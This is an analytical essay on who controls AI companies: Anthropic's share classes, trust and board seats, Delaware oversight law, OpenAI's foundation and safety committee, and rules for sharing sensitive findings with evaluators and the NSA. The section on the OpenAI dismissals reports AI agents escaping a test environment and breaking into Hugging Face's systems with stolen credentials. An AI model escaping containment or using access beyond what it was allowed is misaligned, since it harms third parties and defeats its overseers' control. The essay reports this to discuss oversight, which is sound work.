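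The Founder LLC, a company that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, owns the share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them directs the share's votes. If they can't form a majority, the votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

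Ordinary investors own Class A shares and split the remaining 49.9%. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly own Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Amazon, whose warning about Fable 5 led to the June export controls, owns about 14.6% of Anthropic but can't vote against a director over the company's response.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and a vote only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had already argued that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. Giving employees a say makes this harder for outside investors, but it constrains the founders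 less because the employees work for them.

The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, listed the directors in early October. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen, held the other seats. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

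Judging from this list, the trust's choices probably held three of the six filled seats both when Amodei refused the Pentagon in February and when the export controls arrived in June. They had a majority only for some weeks in between, after Narasimhan joined in April. If the rule on ties already applied, they could not have overruled Amodei in either dispute without persuading his sister or Razavi.

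### Who could stop a deal

Suppose Anthropic's lead negotiator promises an agency a model without its normal safeguards, and several directors think this is dangerous. Amodei, the CEO, could overrule any other executive the same day. But if he had approved the promise himself, the question would go to the board and the trust, whose powers are less direct.

| Who | Power over the deal or the executive | Main limit |
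|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can normally overrule or reassign any other executive | May have approved the deal |
| Board | Can overrule or dismiss any executive, including the chief executive | Needs a majority, and has to know about the deal |
| Trust | Can replace four directors | Has no authority over daily management or strategy |
| Founder LLC | Decides the election of three directors | Four of the seven founders have to agree |
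| Employees | Vote on certain limited matters | No known vote on business decisions |
| Public shareholders | Can sell their shares or sue | Can't outvote the Founder LLC |

The trust would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they disagreed. However, according to a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Both descriptions could be right if this power covers changes to the company itself, such as a merger, but not its contracts.

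The trust did have one right that bears directly on governments. As loops reads the October charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Giving an agency a copy of a model's weights might count as a transfer, but letting it use Claude through a cloud service probably would not.

If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would still be a director, because Delaware directors generally can't remove one another and the Founder LLC controls his seat and two others. He might also keep his say over the founders' vote, depending on the LLC's rules. At least five of the seven founders (both Amodeis, Brown, Clark and Kaplan) have had some responsibility for government work. In a shareholder vote over a government deal, these founders would largely be judging their own work.

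Dismissing an executive doesn't cancel a contract either. The board is most useful before anyone signs, so somebody has to bring it the draft. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave decisions such as releasing a dangerous model to the board.

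### Committees and government matters

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names them but doesn't describe the committee's duties. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no committee for government relations or national security.

The safety and risk committee would be a natural place to discuss an agency's request for a model without safeguards. The audit committee, which US exchanges require listed companies to have, often monitors legal compliance and could take on export licenses. It is less obvious who would review a surveillance clause in a Pentagon contract, or a list of early customers that the White House wants to approve. Some other companies have been more explicit about which committee handles government matters. Lockheed Martin's board has had a committee for classified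 business and security, and Microsoft's has had one that covers public policy.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the election of most directors, as the trust does at Anthropic. According to Zinner, trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after giving the committee advance notice. The committee has no reported veto, but the notice gives Amodei a chance to object to a candidate before the appointment.

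### Political risk in the prospectus

Anthropic's directors can't easily claim to have overlooked the political risk. The company warned investors that its positions on AI safety and its dealings with policymakers could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the risk of renewed export controls. The company didn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

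Anthropic acknowledged that its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential political figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights Amodei's reputation and the Pentagon dispute among the notable risks. Companies often warn investors that a founder might leave, but Anthropic also faces risk from what its founder says in the role. It told investors that it expected to keep speaking about AI policy and supporting political groups, so it has disclosed this risk without promising to reduce it.

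Such warnings are weak evidence of how worried the directors were, because lawyers list every plausible danger to protect the company from lawsuits. But a majority of directors must sign a registration statement, and they can be personally liable for serious errors in it. So they had good reason to ask whether Amodei should clear his essays and interviews with anyone while the company is negotiating with the officials he criticizes.

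### Directors and trustees with government experience

Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House and had earlier been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. He joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, while Amodei was negotiating with the Pentagon. He can tell other directors how Republican officials are likely to see an offer, and recognize when an official is bluffing.

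A director with such contacts may also be tempted to call a former colleague to try to settle a dispute. The company would then have another unofficial negotiator, who might later review the result as a member of the safety and risk committee. There is no public evidence that Liddell has done this. As a simple precaution, directors could report any such conversation to the lead negotiator and stay out of the review.

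The trust also has members with government experience. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists its four members as of October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology.

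When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. This does not make them independent of government. For example, the Pentagon might ask JASON about the reliability of AI models while in court with Anthropic over the same subject, and Stubbs would then have to withdraw from one of the discussions.

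Tino Cuéllar was a trustee from January until August, when he took his present post. The trust apparently appointed both Liddell and Narasimhan during that time (loops inferred Liddell's appointment by elimination). If so, both members of the safety and risk committee owe their seats partly to an executive whose dealings they may have to review. They may still question him closely, but a director appointed after he left the trust would be better placed to do so.

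The move could also affect the remaining trustees. Someone who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its management, even without owning shares. US law addresses a similar problem among auditors. An accounting firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Anthropic could require trustees to wait a year before taking a job there. The trust's undisclosed terms may already include a waiting period, though Cuéllar's immediate move suggests that they don't or that somebody waived it.

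In Cuéllar's favor, he no longer has a say in electing directors, and he may explain the trust's concerns to his colleagues better than an outsider could. The remaining trustees can comment publicly on his work in at least one place, the trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's annual report on its public benefit (Anthropic, 2026). Two of the report's five subjects are safety rules backed by law and AI's effect on democracy and global stability.

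### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware law also requires directors to monitor the company. In the Caremark case of 1996, a Delaware judge held that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Later decisions confirmed that directors also breach this duty if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. Shareholders who sue over such a breach must show bad faith, not just carelessness, so most of these lawsuits fail.

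In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. For an AI company, the closest equivalent to food safety would be the safety of its models. Anthropic's committee is evidence that its board is trying to monitor this risk, provided the committee meets and receives reports.

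In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster ruled that officers must gather information within their own area and deal with serious warnings or report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company, while other officers generally answer for their own departments but may have to report an especially glaring problem elsewhere.

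Laster dismissed the lawsuit that March because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue Fairhurst. The ruling on officers is still a precedent, although it comes from a trial court.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary AI company, is incorporated in Delaware and its compute chief leads talks on early access. Larkfield has an export license that lets analysts at one foreign laboratory use an unreleased model. An engineer warns the compute chief that people elsewhere are logging in, which the license forbids. The compute chief, who wants the foreign government's help with a new data center, tells nobody. A shareholder would have a fairly strong claim against the compute chief, who knew about a legal violation in the area they managed and deliberately kept quiet. The claim would be much weaker if the compute chief had missed the warning in a crowded inbox.

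The compute chief might reply that their job is chips, and that export licenses belong to the general counsel. A court would look at the compute chief's actual responsibilities rather than their title, but the shareholder would have to prove what those responsibilities were. A short board resolution putting the compute chief in charge of access talks would make them easy to prove. It would also give the compute chief a reason to insist on seeing the login records.

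The duty offers much less protection against bad political judgment. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risks, as in a 2009 case over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. An executive who misreads a cabinet secretary and gets a product banned has probably not breached the duty. But an Anthropic executive who knowingly left Fable 5 open to foreign users after the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 would have risked breaching it, because that would have violated the department's order.

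### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's structure is simpler. Its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of that corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors, so Altman has no equivalent of the Founder LLC to protect his board seat.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This power is part of a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, so the company can't quietly drop it. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors of the business consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security matters. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests in such decisions.

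Some members of OpenAI's boards have also worked in government. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined in 2024. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, had led safety work at the government institute that became CAISI. Christiano attends meetings of the business's board as a nonvoting observer, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board.

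The committee could stop Altman from giving an agency a model that the committee considered dangerous. But its power to halt a release did not help in June 2026, when the White House wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 more slowly and to fewer customers. That power also doesn't clearly cover a Pentagon contract for a model already on sale, or the offer of a 5% stake to the government. OpenAI depends on its ordinary directors to oversee such decisions, and many of them also sit on the foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

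OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors objected, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. A board that removed a chief executive during talks with a government could expect similar resistance, and officials would not know who spoke for the company until the dispute was settled.

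### Three lines of defense

A board can also get information from people who don't conduct the negotiations. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*, Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, suggested that AI companies adopt a model common in banking. In the first line, managers handle the risks their own work creates. In the second, specialists in risk, law and compliance advise and check those managers. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether the other two are working and report to the board. The EU code's division between owning, monitoring and auditing risks closely resembles this model.

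Schuett argued that the model helps a company find risks that nobody is covering and helps its board supervise management. He was writing about risks from AI systems, but the model would suit government dealings too. The first line would include the lead negotiator and the teams that have to deliver what the company promises. The second would include export lawyers and safety staff, who would check each promise before the company made it. Auditors would later compare the promises with what happened. For Anthropic's June commitments, they could check whether agencies received new models early enough to test them, and how much computing capacity Brown's department set aside. The directors would then not have to rely on Brown's or Amodei's account.

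Consulting lawyers, safety staff and directors may take too long. Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes on June 12. Those people could hardly have studied the evidence in that time. Consulting more people also increases the chance of a leak.

But a company can settle much of this in advance. Its board could authorize the chief executive, or a deputy if the chief executive is unavailable, to take a model offline immediately, and require whoever does so to explain the decision to directors within a day. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive but reversible, whereas the company can't reliably get back a copy of a model's weights. The board could therefore require a second executive's consent before anyone hands over weights, whatever the deadline. Delaware law allows directors to meet by phone and to delegate decisions to a small committee, which could keep two members on call.

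Most of the year's negotiations also took longer than the 90-minute call. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails for three months, and Anthropic had 18 days after the June order to work out its commitments. Safety staff and lawyers could have checked most of those commitments overnight.

A difference in rank would be harder to overcome than a short deadline. Many banks had three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis, but their risk managers often lacked the standing to stop profitable traders. At Anthropic, a compliance lawyer might have to challenge a promise by Brown, a co-founder with a vote in the Founder LLC. The lawyer would need the right to take the objection directly to one of the four directors the trust elects, because the founders can't vote them out.

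## Who may share sensitive findings with governments and outside evaluators

Safety researchers often can't keep a disagreement inside the company, as a compliance lawyer can by taking an objection to a director, because their work includes explaining models to outsiders. They discuss test results with government specialists, answer questions from private evaluators and compare notes with researchers at rival laboratories. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately telling the US government that they had found weaknesses in encryption.

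### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). METR is a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models, not a regulator, and its staff need a company's consent to see anything confidential.

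The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR, Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarizes the Journal's account as alleging that they gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

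OpenAI's explanation was less specific. In an October 9 statement, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that it did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

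Each of the three researchers gave a different account of what had happened to them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that IT failed to do so, and that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

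Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models "monitorable", meaning humans can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

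Korbak says he was fired for talking to METR, but the other two firings differ. Wang's case concerns an inbox, and Balesni's outside contacts were mainly about a different project. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

### The rules on contact with METR

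OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a clear general rule against sending confidential documents outside without permission and still have no settled rule on what an investigator it invited may see.

On September 12, Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which made it harder to distinguish permitted from unauthorized sharing. An evaluator with that access could open documents that an employee might previously have needed permission to send. If Korbak answered a question in August whose answer METR's staff could have looked up themselves in October, it would be strange to treat his reply as a serious breach. It might still have been one if he shared something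 unrelated to the incident.

Korbak's position also resembles that of a lead negotiator without delegated authority. A "technical point of contact" conducts the conversation, but the title doesn't specify what that person may disclose without asking. Balesni had a similar problem at a higher level. The letter mentions an "understanding" that senior people supported his work, which is much weaker protection than written approval.

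OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, who had shared a document with outside researchers for comment. Aschenbrenner said such discussions were normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues agreed, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. The dispute two years later was also about whether an employee had followed the norms of the time.

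The public evidence doesn't show who is right about the 2026 dismissals. OpenAI has not released the findings of its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favorably. By October 9 the company had answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement, but it had not disclosed the specific violations. Privacy is a reasonable ground for withholding those details, but it hardly justifies withholding the company's policy on contact with evaluators, which OpenAI could publish without revealing anything about the three researchers.

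The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which has no known power to review a dismissal. They did not ask for their jobs back. Their requests included clear rules on working with outside safety groups, so that employees would not have to guess what the company allows.

### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects bank transactions and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A faster method of solving them would be a discovery, but attackers could also use it to break the encryption. A company that finds such a method has to warn the people who can replace the encryption while not helping attackers.

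VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google, went to the NSA and CAISI to tell them that progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These talks had been going on since the summer. VandeHei doesn't name his sources or the people who spoke for each company.

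On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, as quoted in PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

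On Thursday the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to stay with a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei's sources also described a request to pause, though he could not establish whether every company complied.

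The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, December 8, 2026). An agency's public denial deserves some weight against anonymous sources, but two news organizations reported the request separately. In a statement published three days before Barrett's article, the companies neither confirmed nor denied the request. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing down.

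### The joint statement of December 5

In a joint statement published on their websites, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They are also unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic had published that Monday, which many readers had confused with the secret findings.

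The companies reported several steps they had taken or were taking:

- They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They were adding safeguards to commercial and internal models, so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

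Only the last of these has a deadline. Outsiders could check part of it by examining the companies' public websites and services, but they can't check how many people have seen the findings. The companies did not announce a pause in research or promise to keep future work within a team coordinating with the NSA.

They did describe "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. "Consultation" doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree, and neither does "collaborate" in President Trump's June order on early access. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private laboratory's discovery doesn't automatically become a state secret. If the NSA had wanted the findings withheld and Anthropic had wanted to publish them, someone at Anthropic would have had to decide whether to publish.

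No executive signed the companies' statement, and it doesn't name a spokesperson for either company or identify who controls access to the findings. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's security and preparedness staff would be natural candidates, but that is a guess based on their ordinary duties. On the government's side, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement under his own name, and that the White House circulated it with the companies' text.

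Trump's June order lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's classified assessments of models with developers and researchers (letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Neither company has published an equivalent rule for what its researchers may tell the NSA.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 limits a company's rules on outside contact. It forbids AI developers to adopt or enforce a rule that stops certain employees from reporting serious dangers. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes all three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Protected employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

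The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety provisions or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A researcher who thinks a model is merely less safe than the company claims might not qualify.

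METR is not on SB 53's list of permitted recipients, because it is neither a government authority nor part of the company. An employee who gives METR a confidential document against company policy therefore gets little protection from SB 53, even if reporting the same facts to the attorney general would have been lawful. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who discloses it to a private evaluator.

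In 2024, AI company employees asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitably expert independent organization. They did so in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were internal. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators then asked the company to whom its whistleblower channels report. This matters when an employee's complaint is about the executive who receives it.

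Korbak and his colleagues presented their outside contacts as ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. Most exchanges with an evaluator are ordinary work, so the company's own rules have to provide most of the protection for them.

### What a workable rule would specify

Larkfield, the imaginary AI company, could write a one-page rule for sharing sensitive findings. The rule would need different terms for evaluators and agencies, because an evaluator investigating an accident needs to ask about many things, while an agency receiving a dangerous discovery needs to know only about that discovery.

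| What the rule settles | Evaluator investigating an incident | Agency receiving a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | A named contact, a deputy, and any employee the evaluator asks to interview | The researchers who made the finding, with a security officer |
| About what | Anything relevant to the incident, except a written list of exclusions such as model weights and customers' data | The finding, its severity and the systems at risk, with the method going only to cleared specialists |
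| Whose approval | None for permitted subjects, and the head of security for exclusions | The head of safety, who also records each disclosure |
| How to appeal a refusal | To the chief risk officer within a day, then to a director on the safety committee | The same route, with an answer within hours if attackers may already know |

Suppose the evaluator asks for logs that would show why Larkfield's monitoring missed an escaped agent. The logs also contain details of a new training method, which is on the list of exclusions, so the contact asks the head of security, who refuses. The contact appeals, and the chief risk officer orders a version with the training details removed. The contact would have a dated record of what Larkfield approved, and the company could not later punish the contact for sending it. If Larkfield had refused entirely, the evaluator could have reported that it did not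 see the logs.

The rule also needs to state that no employee has to get approval or finish an internal appeal before making a report that whistleblower law protects. Otherwise, a nervous employee could read the approval column as a ban on calling the attorney general. Larkfield could extend the same protection to confidential reports made to its chosen evaluator, though SB 53 doesn't require this.

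Contacts who work on unsettled questions also need protection from rule changes during an investigation. If Larkfield changes the rule, the new version should apply only to disclosures made after the change. An employee who is unsure about the rule could then ask for a written answer and rely on it.

### A single channel or direct contact

A company has good reasons to send everything through one authorized person. Fewer people then know a dangerous method, which makes it harder to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work on encryption. A single channel also prevents confusion like that at Larkfield, where three employees gave an agency three different answers. In a real example of the danger, the Pentagon used one executive's remark against Anthropic's whole leadership.

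The confusion of early December is a weaker argument for central control than it seems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the disclosure as messy and so short on detail that people speculated about the collapse of online banking. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. But nothing suggests that researchers caused the confusion by talking too freely. The companies and the government were already consulting on what to disclose, and they still issued warnings that seemed to contradict each other.

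Direct contact with technical staff lets outsiders hear disagreement within a company. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies gave House committee staff separate classified briefings in April. Each company could choose its speakers, which is normal for a briefing but would be a serious flaw in an investigation. A policy executive may sincerely report that a model passed its tests without knowing that two of the people who ran them thought they were too easy. Anthropic's technical staff joined the June talks on Fable 5 partly because the company's negotiators could not settle such questions themselves.

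The company may also have a commercial reason to keep researchers with doubts away from officials. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, though he doesn't identify them. If that is right, one candid answer to the NSA could delay a product. An executive who controls the only channel to officials would be under pressure to send the more confident researcher to the meeting.

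On balance, a company should send promises and dangerous technical methods through a single channel, but let researchers speak directly about facts and their own judgments. Larkfield's researcher could tell an evaluator "I think the monitoring is inadequate" without permission, but could not offer to delay the release. Officials and evaluators would have to treat such opinions as personal. Some researchers will be wrong, and an outsider who hears only from the most worried will get a distorted picture too, so it is better for evaluators to choose whom to interview than to wait for volunteers.

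Encryption is the hardest case for this division because just knowing that a particular system has a weakness can help an attacker. A small team with restricted access is therefore sensible. But its members have few colleagues they can discuss doubts with, and if they all report to one executive, the NSA may hear only that executive's view of how urgent the danger is. Each member should therefore be able to speak privately with the agency's specialists.
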